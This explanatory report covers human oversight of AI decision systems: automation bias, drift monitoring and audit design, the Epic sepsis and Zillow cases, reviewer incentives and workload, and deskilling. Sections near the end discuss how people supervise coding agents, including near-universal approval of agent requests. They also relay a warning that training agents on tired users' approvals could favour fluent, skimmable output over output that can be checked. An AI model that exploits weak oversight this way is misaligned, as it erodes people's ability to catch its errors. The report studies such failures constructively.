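The explanation for the effect of the label is also uncertain. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou says that people take strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. In the paper's statistical analysis, the perceived ability of the grader accounts for most of the effect. However, teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both conditions, although the gap was smaller when the grade was harsh. They also gave these ratings after grading. The Monash article describes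 younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. The effect was statistically clear only in those groups, but Goulas and colleagues warn that some differences between groups could be due to chance.

An asymmetry like this would matter because harsh errors may fall more on some groups than others. If an AI marked one group of students down more often, teachers who let its harsh grades stand would pass the disadvantage on. In an experiment on oversight of discrimination by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI that discriminated or one designed to be fair. They followed the two AIs about equally. One possible explanation is that discrimination is a pattern across many cases, while a reviewer sees one applicant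 at a time and can usually find a plausible reason for each recommendation.

Overrides can also introduce unfairness that wasn't in the AI's output. For instance, the less successful bail judges said they gave weight to race, which the algorithm's scores didn't include. A check for discrimination therefore has to cover the final decisions and compare them with the AI's recommendations.

### Whether people accept the decision

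Organisations also keep people involved because staff and customers may then be more willing to accept the result. This effect is separate from any effect on decision quality, and acceptance can rise while quality falls, or the reverse.

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an online experiment in which 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a maths test, based on nine facts about each student. Participants chose whether to get a recommendation from a statistical model or from another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while the other could change it. Being able to change it raised the share of choices in favour of the model from 66% to about 73%. It also made the predictions slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0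 percentile points instead of 17.4, yet participants who could make changes were more confident in their predictions.

These participants changed 63% of the recommendations, so they weren't simply accepting what the model gave them. But they changed the worst ones less often than the rest (60% against 64%), and by smaller amounts. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the human monitors failed to act as an emergency brake. That may be too harsh, because the participants had only the facts that the model had already used and received no feedback. Students whose results are far from the prediction have misleading profiles, and a reviewer can't tell from the profile alone that it is misleading. The findings apply to reviewers who have no private information, so they can't show how well a teacher who knew the student would have done.

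Whereas that experiment studied people who used the algorithm themselves, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) studied customers who receive the advice, at a large German savings bank that was considering personal loans as an investment for its customers. In the first stage, 27 bankers each assessed ten past loans and recommended whether to invest, before and after seeing an AI's estimate of the risk. The bankers and the AI had the same seven facts about each loan. The bankers' final recommendations agreed with the AI's in 70% of cases and were three percentage points less accurate than the AI's. That difference could easily be due to chance, but with so few bankers, the experiment could also have missed a real loss of accuracy of several points.

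In the second stage, 130 customers in two branches decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans, first without advice and then with it. The advice came from the AI alone, from a banker working with the AI, or from the same banker and AI but with no mention of the AI. After adjustment for differences in the advice, customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the banker with the AI than the AI alone. On the four loans where both gave identical advice, 79% of decisions matched it when it came from the banker with the AI, and 68% when it came from the AI alone.

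Knowing that the banker had used an AI made no significant difference to customers, so the idea of combining two sources doesn't seem to have attracted them. In a follow-up experiment online, Yang and colleagues traced the effect mainly to emotional trust in the adviser, and found no sign that people expected the advice to be more accurate. The field result is also weaker because the bank told customers how accurate the AI was but gave no figure for the banker working unaided, and the descriptions differed in other ways. The online experiment used identical advice and the same stated accuracy. The difference there was smaller, at 71% against 65%, and fell just short of statistical significance before the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

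Customers who received the banker's version also earned about 45% more on the researchers' logarithmic measure. That measure gives heavy weight to avoiding a near-total loss, so average earnings may have risen by less. The banker's version and the AI's own advice were each right for seven of the ten loans, so the gain came from customers following the advice, not from the advice being more accurate.

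The net result of these two effects depends on how good the advice is. Suppose customers follow an AI's advice 68% of the time and a banker's 79% of the time, and are right half the time when they go their own way. If the advice from either source is right 70% of the time, the banker's involvement raises the share of good decisions from 63.6% to 65.8%. If the banker's changes reduce the accuracy of the advice to 67%, the share is 63.4%, slightly below the 63.6% for the AI alone. If the advice from both is right only 40% of the time, the banker's involvement reduces the share from 43.2% to 42.1%, because customers more often follow advice that is less accurate than their own judgement.

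## Monitoring an AI system's performance over time

A person can review each case carefully and still fail to notice that the AI is getting worse, as most participants in the heart-sound experiment did. Monitoring pools the results of many cases, so it can reveal problems that no single case would.

Drift can start in several ways. A bank may begin to attract self-employed applicants, who were rare in the training data. Interest rates may rise, so that the same income and debts carry a higher risk of default. A software update may change a field from yearly to monthly income, which corrupts the model's inputs even though the borrowers are the same. In medicine, *From Algorithm to Bedside* lists changes in coding practice, laboratory equipment, patients and earlier stages of care as causes. It adds that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated. According to a study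 cited in *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, only about 9% of healthcare AI models approved by the US regulator had plans for surveillance after deployment.

Errors can also be concentrated in one group. Suppose a fifth of applicants live in rural areas, and the AI's error rate rises from 2% to 7% for them but stays at 2% for everyone else. The overall rate rises only to 3%, and an officer who sees 50 applications a day would see an average of less than one error a day among rural applicants. A slow decline is just as hard for the officer to notice. If the error rate rises by a tenth of a percentage point each month, no month looks different from the one before, but after a year the rate has risen from 2% to 3.2%.

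### Choosing a measure

The choice of measure determines which failures monitoring can detect. As the loan example showed, a bank that tracked only ranking would miss a loss of calibration. *Validation is not enough*, a study of AI systems used in hospitals, identified this as a recurrent failure, in which the predicted probabilities stopped matching the outcomes but the ranking remained accurate. In other cases, performance declined after staff changed how they worked, although the patients had changed little.

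Measured performance also depends on whether the evaluation counts patients or individual scores. The Epic Sepsis Model, which many US hospitals use to warn of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), produces a new score for each patient every 15 minutes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the model's second version both ways on the same 31,951 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they used every score separately. The share of alerts that were correct was 14.5% by the first method and 4% by the second. The per-patient figures suit a hospital that wants a watch list, while the per-score figures are closer to what a nurse who has to respond to each alert will experience.

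### How many cases to audit

The organisation then needs the true answer for a sample of cases. The sample should be random and include cases that nobody questioned, because reviewers' complaints reveal only the errors they noticed. If the usual error rate is p₀ and the organisation wants to detect a rise to p₁, the number of cases it needs is roughly

n = [ (1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

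The 1.645 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rate has not changed (a one-sided test), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of an alarm if the rate has risen to p₁.

| Rise in the error rate | Audited cases needed |
|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | About 390 |
| 2% to 4%, but auditors find only half the errors | About 790 |
| 2% to 3% | About 1,400 |
| 2% to 2.1% | About 123,000 |

In 390 cases, the organisation would expect about 8 errors at the old rate and 16 at the doubled rate, and it should raise the alarm at 13. Auditors who find only half the errors would see the rate rise from 1% to 2% instead of from 2% to 4%, and would need about twice as many cases to detect the change. This assumes that the same auditors measured the starting rate. If the 2% starting rate came from a more thorough study, these auditors would measure 2% after the true rate doubled, and the organisation would see no change.

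The last row shows why comparing each month with the previous one is impractical for detecting slow decline. Comparing with the rate at launch is much easier, since after a year the rate has risen from 2% to 3.2%, a difference that takes only about 1,000 cases to detect. Breaking results down by group also helps. Detecting the rural problem takes about 1,400 cases using the overall rate but only about 80 using rural cases alone, although the approximation is rough with so few errors. Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. With five groups tested at the 5% level, there is a 23% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing is wrong.

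Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. A monthly test at the 5% level has a 46% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year. Setting the level at 1% cuts this to 11%, but detecting a doubled error rate then takes about 600 audited cases instead of 390. At 50 audits a week, even 390 cases take about eight weeks. An AI that handles 1,000 cases a week would make nearly 160 extra errors in that time if its error rate had doubled.

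Someone also has to act on the alarm. *SMART*, a proposal for documenting clinical AI, includes an example plan in which staff review calibration and ranking by subgroup every quarter. They revalidate the model if its AUC drops below 0.72 or the frequency of the condition shifts by more than 10%. Writing down the triggers in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result. The plan should also name who may restrict the AI and who may stop it, who needn't be the same person. For instance, a duty manager could send all rural applications to officers the same day, while a director decides whether to withdraw the model. Restricting first makes sense where a pause would do little harm, but switching off a useful hospital warning system because of a false alarm may harm patients.

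### Outcomes that come late, never, or changed

An audit needs true outcomes, which may take a long time to arrive. In *Validation is not enough*, the outcome for a sepsis model typically arrived 3 to 14 days after the prediction, and a borrower can take years to default on a loan. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests monitoring an earlier outcome as a warning, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts survival at 30 days. This shortens the delay but can mislead, because a new treatment might postpone deaths past the fifth day without preventing them.

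Some outcomes are never observed, as with the jailed defendants and refused borrowers discussed earlier. A bank can address this with a random holdout, approving a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. If the bank approves 200 applicants who each have a 15% chance of default, the payoffs used earlier (£600 gained on a repaid loan and £6,000 lost on a default) imply an average loss of £390 per approval, or £78,000 in total. The bank can then estimate the default rate of such applicants to within about five percentage points. Smaller loans would reduce the cost, but the results might not apply to larger loans, because borrowers may be more likely to repay £1,000 than £10,000.

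Outcomes can also change because people acted on the prediction. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) describe in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* how a correct warning looks false when clinicians prevent the predicted harm. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, and treatment prevents half of those deteriorations. The records show 20 deteriorations, so the model appears to be right 20% of the time instead of 40%. Its apparent accuracy will fall further if clinicians get better at responding to its warnings.

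A holdout addresses this problem by hiding the AI's predictions from staff in a random share of cases. Hospitals already do something similar before launch. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a silent trial, in which the model runs on real patients but nobody treating them sees its output. Keeping a small holdout after launch would continue to provide outcomes unaffected by the predictions, but the patients in it would lose any benefit from the warnings. If the warnings prevent one death per 1,000 patients, hiding them for 2,000 patients would result in about two more deaths. That is hard to defend once the benefit is well established, but easier while nobody knows whether the warnings help.

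### Auditors who see the AI's answer

When no later outcome shows whether the AI was right, auditors have to decide the right answer themselves. If they see the AI's answer first, they may anchor on it, as the Greek teachers did with suggested grades, and miss errors for the same reason the original reviewers did. Hiding the AI's answer prevents this, but when an auditor is wrong and the AI is right, the audit will count the disagreement as an AI error.

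For example, if an AI gets 20 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases wrong and an auditor who can't see its answers gets 3% wrong, the auditor will disagree with the AI about 49 times, and the AI will be right in about 29 of those cases. If a second blind auditor is added and the two make unrelated mistakes, both will wrongly contradict the AI in only about one case, and both will catch about 19 of its 20 errors. A third person can settle the cases where the auditors differ.

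At £30 a case, auditing 390 cases costs £11,700 with one auditor and £23,400 with two, plus a little for the third person's time. Using two auditors also lets the organisation estimate roughly how many errors the audit misses. Suppose one auditor finds 12 confirmed errors and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second auditor found half of the first one's errors, so the 10 are probably about half of the total, which would be 20. Together they found 16, so about four remain. The true number is probably higher, because some errors are hard for anyone to find. If an X-ray misleads the AI and both auditors in the same way, only a later outcome or a better test would reveal the error, even with blinding.

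### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a health-records company, built the first version of its sepsis model from records of more than 400,000 patient encounters between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation, a test by outsiders on patients whose data the developer hadn't used.

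They examined 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, about 18% of the total, and missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis. The alerts also rarely gave clinicians new information, since the model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received timely antibiotics.

Epic's sepsis prediction tool had an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributes the gap to how Epic defined the outcome. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. A model built that way can score well by recognising cases that doctors have already spotted. Singh said that Epic's analysis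 wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the clinically meaningful one.

The study measured performance only once, so it can't establish that the model drifted, though people sometimes cite this case as an example of drift. The model may never have worked well at Michigan. A silent trial there could have revealed the problem before any doctor received an alert.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. Both versions scored the same patients, but only the second raised alerts.

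| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC across the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis, at a threshold that catches 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version did better at every site, but the sites still differed a great deal. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 in one system and 37 in another, so a hospital that used another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available. At Michigan these were 30% of sepsis cases, so the model caught about 42% of all cases there. An audit by age, sex, race and ethnicity found no major differences beyond those explained by how common sepsis was in each group.

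Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the alerts may have contaminated the outcomes. They defined sepsis partly by orders for cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the alert look correct. Since only the second version raised alerts, this would make it look better in the comparison. The rate of sepsis didn't change when the hospitals switched, which suggests the effect was small. Running both versions silently would have avoided the problem, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. Wong and colleagues didn't examine whether the new model saves lives. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the new version, while more than 100 still used the old one.

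### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018 through a service called Zillow Offers, which renovated and resold them. It closed the business in November 2021. Zillow Group (2021) announced a write-down of about $304 million on homes it had bought for more than it now expected to sell them for, and forecast another $240 million to $265 million in losses in the next quarter.

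Zillow Group's chief executive, Rich Barton, said on a 2021 earnings call that the business depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead. The company had aimed to stay within two percentage points of breaking even on each home, but its margin went from a gain of 5.8% in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth. The finance chief said that the forecasts had lagged behind rapid price growth early in the year, and that growth then slowed sharply.

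Forecasting was only one of the reasons the company gave. Barton also cited shortages of renovation capacity, the small share of sellers who accepted an offer (about 10%) and, above all, the capital at risk. He said Zillow could fix its forecasts in most markets but would have to become far larger to make steady profits, and that errors at that scale might endanger the whole company.

Investors who sued Zillow gave a different account, according to a court order reprinted in Zillow Group's 2026 petition to the Supreme Court. They allege that managers who wanted to catch up with competitors raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%, while the company credited better pricing models for the growth in purchases. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, in *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2022), also recorded a claim that a new offer process in some markets had removed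 the human pricing expert. On this account, people began adjusting prices in bulk instead of checking them individually.

No court has ruled on whether this is true. The courts have decided only that investors may sue as a group, and the Supreme Court declined to review that decision on 5 October 2026, as WLF's *Zillow Group, Inc. v. Jaeger* (2026) reports. Zillow argued on appeal that it hadn't disclosed the manual adjustments until after the closure, so the dispute seems to be about their size and effect rather than whether they existed.

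The two accounts imply different faults. If the forecasts were wrong, Zillow needed to compare them with sale prices to catch the error. If managers added too much to the algorithm's prices, the forecasts could have matched sale prices while the company overpaid. Telling these faults apart requires a record of the algorithm's price, each human adjustment and the final offer. The delay between buying and selling homes made either fault harder to catch. Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032, so it learned the sale price of about one home for every three it bought.

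### Watching AI agents instead of approving each step

Someone supervising an AI agent can approve each action before it happens, or let the agent work and interrupt it when something looks wrong. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined how people supervise agents, using millions of interactions, including some with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can turn this off.

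Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from 5% to about 9%, according to a summary of the study by jc-aiwiki. Experienced users therefore seem to rely less on approving steps and more on watching the agent.

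Other explanations are possible. Anthropic notes that some users may be setting up the product to suit preferences they already had. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than those who gave up. Someone who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing approval, so they have less need to interrupt it.

People accept nearly all the approval requests they see. Resilient Cyber puts the rate at 93%, and *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026) puts it at 97% for single commands, attributing the figure to Anthropic's data. Both articles are secondary accounts. An approval rate also doesn't show whether people are checking the requests. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are harmful and a user rejects 30. The approval rate is 97% whether she caught all 20 harmful requests or none of them.

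These figures measure how often people approve or interrupt, not how many errors they prevent. The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues did measure errors, but it didn't compare approving each step with watching. A test comparing the two would randomly assign people to one or the other, plant known harmful actions in the agent's work, and count how many got through. It should also record how far each action had gone when the person stepped in, since someone who interrupts late can still restore a file that has a backup but can't recall a sent email.

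## The reviewer's incentives, authority, workload and skill

Two equally able reviewers may treat the same AI output differently because only one has to explain an override that turns out to be wrong, or because one has fifteen minutes for the case and the other has three. The organisation sets most of these conditions when it designs the job.

### Blame for a failed override

Suppose a loan officer approves an applicant whom the AI recommended refusing, and the applicant defaults. Her manager will probably ask why she ignored the AI. If she had refused the loan, nobody would have questioned her decision, because there would have been no way to learn whether the applicant would have repaid.

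McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model what this does to decisions. A person chooses between a safe action, such as refusing a loan, and a risky one, such as approving it. Playing safe when the outcome would have been good costs c₁, and taking the risk when the outcome is bad costs c₂. She should therefore take the risk only if the probability of a bad outcome is no higher than

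c₁ / (c₁ + c₂).

With the bank's earlier figures of £600 and £6,000, this is the familiar cut-off of 9.1%. The model then adds a personal loss, Δ, which she suffers only if she takes the risk against a safe recommendation and it goes wrong. After such a recommendation, her cut-off becomes

c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ).

If the blame is as bad for her as losing another £6,000, the cut-off falls to 4.8%. She will then refuse an applicant whose risk she puts at 7%, although the bank would gain £138 on average by lending. Her 7% estimate already accounts for both the AI's recommendation and her private information, and may be exactly right. The blame has changed only her cut-off, so teaching her to combine probabilities better wouldn't help.

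The model also includes blame for choosing a safe option when the AI recommends a risky one. McLaughlin and Spiess expect this blame to be weaker in many institutions. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer but is unlikely to face a malpractice suit, and a manager who rejects a good job applicant never sees how well that person would have worked. They also derive the same pattern from loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. If a reviewer compares her result with what she would have got by following the AI, a failed override hurts more even if nobody else hears about it.

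In this model, blame can lead a reviewer to make worse decisions with a recommendation than without one. Suppose she reviews 1,000 cases, half good and half bad, and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. Working alone, she is right 90% of the time and makes 100 errors. An AI that is right 60% of the time, with errors unrelated to hers, recommends the safe action in 500 cases, but 200 of these are good cases, where the safe action is wrong. If a failed override is more than six times as bad for her as any other mistake, she takes the safe action in all 500 and makes 200 errors. She follows her own view in the other 500 and makes 50 more, for a total of 250 errors, compared with 100 without the AI.

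One remedy is for the AI to recommend the safe action less often than it would take that action if it decided alone. Another is to let the AI withhold its recommendation when it is unsure. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, if withholding a recommendation brings no blame, some policy of this kind does at least as well as both the person alone and the AI alone. In the example, withholding every recommendation would bring the errors back down to 100.

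Managers could also change how they assign blame. If they criticised every mistake in proportion to the harm it did, whether or not the officer had followed the AI, her cut-off would return to 9.1%. To do this, they would need information about the good borrowers she refused, and a random holdout can supply some of it.

All these results assume that the person uses her private information perfectly, so any extra pressure to follow the AI must do harm. Real reviewers often use their information imperfectly. Most of the bail judges described earlier raised misconduct by overriding, and some pressure to comply might have improved their decisions. An organisation should therefore find out whether its reviewers' overrides help before making overrides easier.

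### Who has the final say

The earlier model of effort assumed the reviewer had the right to decide. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans ask whether she or the AI should have that right when having it affects how hard she works. In their model, the AI's choices match the firm's goals better than hers do, but the firm also wants her to work to learn about the options. Authority motivates her to do so because what she learns then affects the outcome.

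A simplified version with invented numbers shows the trade-off. A hiring manager has a favourite candidate for each vacancy, whom she can identify only by studying the applications. In 90% of vacancies, her favourite is also the best candidate for the firm. The AI either finds the firm's best candidate or gives no answer. Before she knows whether the AI has an answer, the manager has to decide whether to study the applications, which takes effort she values at 30% of her gain from getting her favourite. The firm can't observe her effort or pay her for it. If neither she nor the AI finds anyone, the firm hires the wrong person.

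When the AI is in charge, any choice it makes is final, so the reviewer's work matters only when the AI doesn't choose a candidate. When the reviewer is in charge, she can always choose her favourite, or take the AI's candidate if she hasn't studied the applications.

| Chance that the AI has an answer | Best hires, AI in charge | Best hires, manager in charge |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 96.5% (she works) | 90% (she works) |
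| 75% | 75% (she doesn't) | 90% (she works) |
| 85% | 85% (she doesn't) | 85% (she doesn't) |
| 95% | 95% (she doesn't) | 95% (she doesn't) |

With the 65% AI in charge, she expects to choose in 35% of vacancies, which is worth the 30% cost. With the 75% AI she would choose in only 25%, so she stops working and the share of best hires falls by more than twenty points. A firm with the 75% AI would do better to put the manager in charge. If the AIs cost the same, the firm would prefer the 65% AI to every other AI in the table. To do better without her, the firm would need an AI that found the best candidate more than 96.5% of the time.

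In Miller's (2020) article for Stanford's business school, Athey describes four arrangements that the theory can produce, including "replacement", "unreliable" and "augmentation" AI. A replacement AI is good enough to decide without human effort. An unreliable AI makes the decision but fails often enough that people keep putting in effort, like the 65% AI here. With augmentation AI, people still make the decision, and a good AI supports them without removing their motivation.

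With the fourth, "antagonistic" AI, the person is in charge but the AI's choices tend to conflict with her preferences, so she works to get her own way. Suppose the firm replaced the 85% AI with one that sometimes picked the wrong candidate, and that picked the manager's favourite for only half of all vacancies. If she did no work, she would get her favourite half the time. Working would gain her the other 50%, well above the 30% needed to justify the effort. She would study the applications, and the firm would hire the best candidate 90% of the time instead of 85%.

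If managers prefer to hire people who resemble them, an AI trained on their past decisions will probably copy that preference. A firm could train an unbiased AI instead, but managers who still have the final say may then read every application just to make a case for the candidate who resembles them. Letting the AI overrule them would remove that bias, but it would also remove much of their motivation to read the applications.

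Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters supports the claim that people work less with a better AI, but gives only weak evidence that their decisions get worse. The theoretical case for buying a less accurate AI also depends on the firm having no cheaper way to motivate people. In the example, if the firm cut the manager's burden of studying applications from 30% to 20%, perhaps by relieving her of other duties, she would keep working even with the 75% AI in charge, and 97.5% of hires would be the best ones, which is a better result than with the worse AI.

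### Minutes per case

AI often leaves reviewers less time for each case, because it produces cases for review faster than people did. Five reviewers with six hours each for casework have a total of 1,800 minutes a day.

| Cases a day | Minutes per case | Share that could get a ten-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 15 | 100% |
| 300 | 6 | 60% |
| 600 | 3 | 30% |
| 1,800 | 1 | 10% |

The AI may also shorten each check, for example by collecting the documents in one place. At 600 cases a day, the team can keep up without lowering its standards only if a proper check now takes three minutes instead of ten. People who write business plans that count the extra cases as savings usually assume this without timing the checks.

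In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had a better experience when they looked for the kinds of mistakes the AI tended to make, or concentrated on borderline grades. These were design workshops with four small groups, so they can't show how many errors the time pressure caused.

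Two studies of human review without AI measured the effect of giving reviewers less time. In a small 2015 experiment by Sokolovskaya and colleagues, five radiologists read CT scans at their normal speed and at about twice that speed. The share of reports with a major miss rose from 10% to about 27% at the faster speed. Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman (2017) studied US patent examiners, who get less time for each application when they are promoted. With less time, the examiners searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, including more of doubtful validity. The patent study is the closer parallel to a throughput target because it covers real work over years.

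Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept an automated reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit. Overload made these clinicians reject the computer's advice more often, while users of coding agents accept nearly every request. Both groups seem to choose whichever response takes the least effort. A designer can therefore expect a rushed reviewer to approve if approval takes one click and rejection requires a written reason.

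### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer with enough time still needs to know the work, and Bainbridge's warning about lost practice applies here too. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who may lose the feel for what a contract leaves out after two years of reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of drafting their own.

The best-known evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that might become cancer. An AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors' performance *without* the AI changed after they began using it routinely. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one growth of a common precancerous type.

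*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. It covered 1,443 examinations, all without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months afterwards, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

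Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the interval doesn't account for other changes between the two periods. The researchers didn't assign AI exposure at random, so patients may have differed from one season to the next, and detection may already have been falling for some other reason. The association remained after statistical adjustment, with the odds of finding an adenoma 31% lower after the AI was introduced, but adjustment can only account for what the researchers measured. A comparison with similar centres that never introduced the AI would have helped, because a fall there too would have pointed to another cause.

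*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
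|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the inexperienced doctors' gain while they had the AI. After the AI was removed, neither group differed clearly from where it had started.

This doesn't prove that the doctors kept their skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is consistent with a true fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice for well over a year, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Some doctors improved, but three in each group did worse at the end than at the beginning.

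Another difference between the two studies is that the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once people go back to working unaided. That would be reassuring for a hospital that stops using an AI, but less so for one whose AI fails unexpectedly during regular use, because its staff would be in the same position as the Polish doctors.

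Other studies of colonoscopy give weak reasons for optimism. Pedersen and colleagues describe a study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline over three years of AI use, and doctors who were already good at detection learnt faster. Three years is long enough for ordinary experience to raise performance, so the study can't separate that from the effect of the AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better than those who trained without it. It compared only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could have produced the difference.

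Even if the drop in unaided detection seen in Poland is real, patients as a whole could still benefit. Suppose a clinic adopts the AI, and its detection rate rises by four percentage points in examinations that use the AI and falls by six points in those that don't. The clinic will then find growths in more patients overall if it uses the AI in over 60% of examinations.

### The case of AI agents

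In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the problem is worse with agents. Someone using an agent has to pursue her own goal, follow a long stream of plans and actions, and approve steps as a task expert, often faster than she can read them. They say this oversight makes her worse at overseeing, because she practises less of the underlying work, gets tired of approving, and starts to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes.

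They also warn that developers may treat approvals as a sign that an agent did well and train later versions on them. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training will favour that kind of output, which makes careful review even less likely.

Their remedies include regular work without the AI, enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and separating the reviewer's job from that of anyone who benefits from an approval. They also propose tracking whether review time falls while approval rates stay the same, or whether it fails to rise for more complex work. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure, for instance by leaving a page open. Breaks, rotation and planted errors have the advantage of not depending on reviewers to notice their own tiredness.

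The paper considers three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these are necessary, but point out that an explanation is of little use to someone who has stopped reading, and that no interface can fix a shift that is too long. The third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has yet demonstrated such alignment, and that training on user preferences can't be relied on to produce it if users' judgement has deteriorated.

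The reply about adaptation is the least secure. It relies partly on users' own reports and partly on a brain-activity study of people writing essays with a language model, which didn't test whether they became worse at catching an AI's errors. The Norwegian trial also gives some reason to think people recover. Much of the other evidence concerns people who used AI to do a task, so it can't establish that overseeing an agent reduces skill in the same way. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most work on oversight is either conceptual argument or controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. That gap equally weakens the claim that users will decline and confident claims that they will adapt.

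Breaks, realistic workloads and unaided practice would be sensible even if skill loss turned out to be small. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, likewise argue that agents need more than a human in the loop, and make separate recommendations for agent builders and the organisations that deploy agents. Samir Passi co-wrote both works, so neither independently supports the other.

### What the law asks of overseers

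Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These systems include many of those used in hiring and credit scoring. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to intervene in the system's operation or stop it.

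Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to make it possible for overseers to stay aware of automation bias, although the World Economic Forum describes it as requiring overseers themselves to stay alert. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a share of errors that overseers must catch. A bank could give a well-trained officer full power to override the system but only 90 seconds per application, and people could then dispute whether her oversight was effective.

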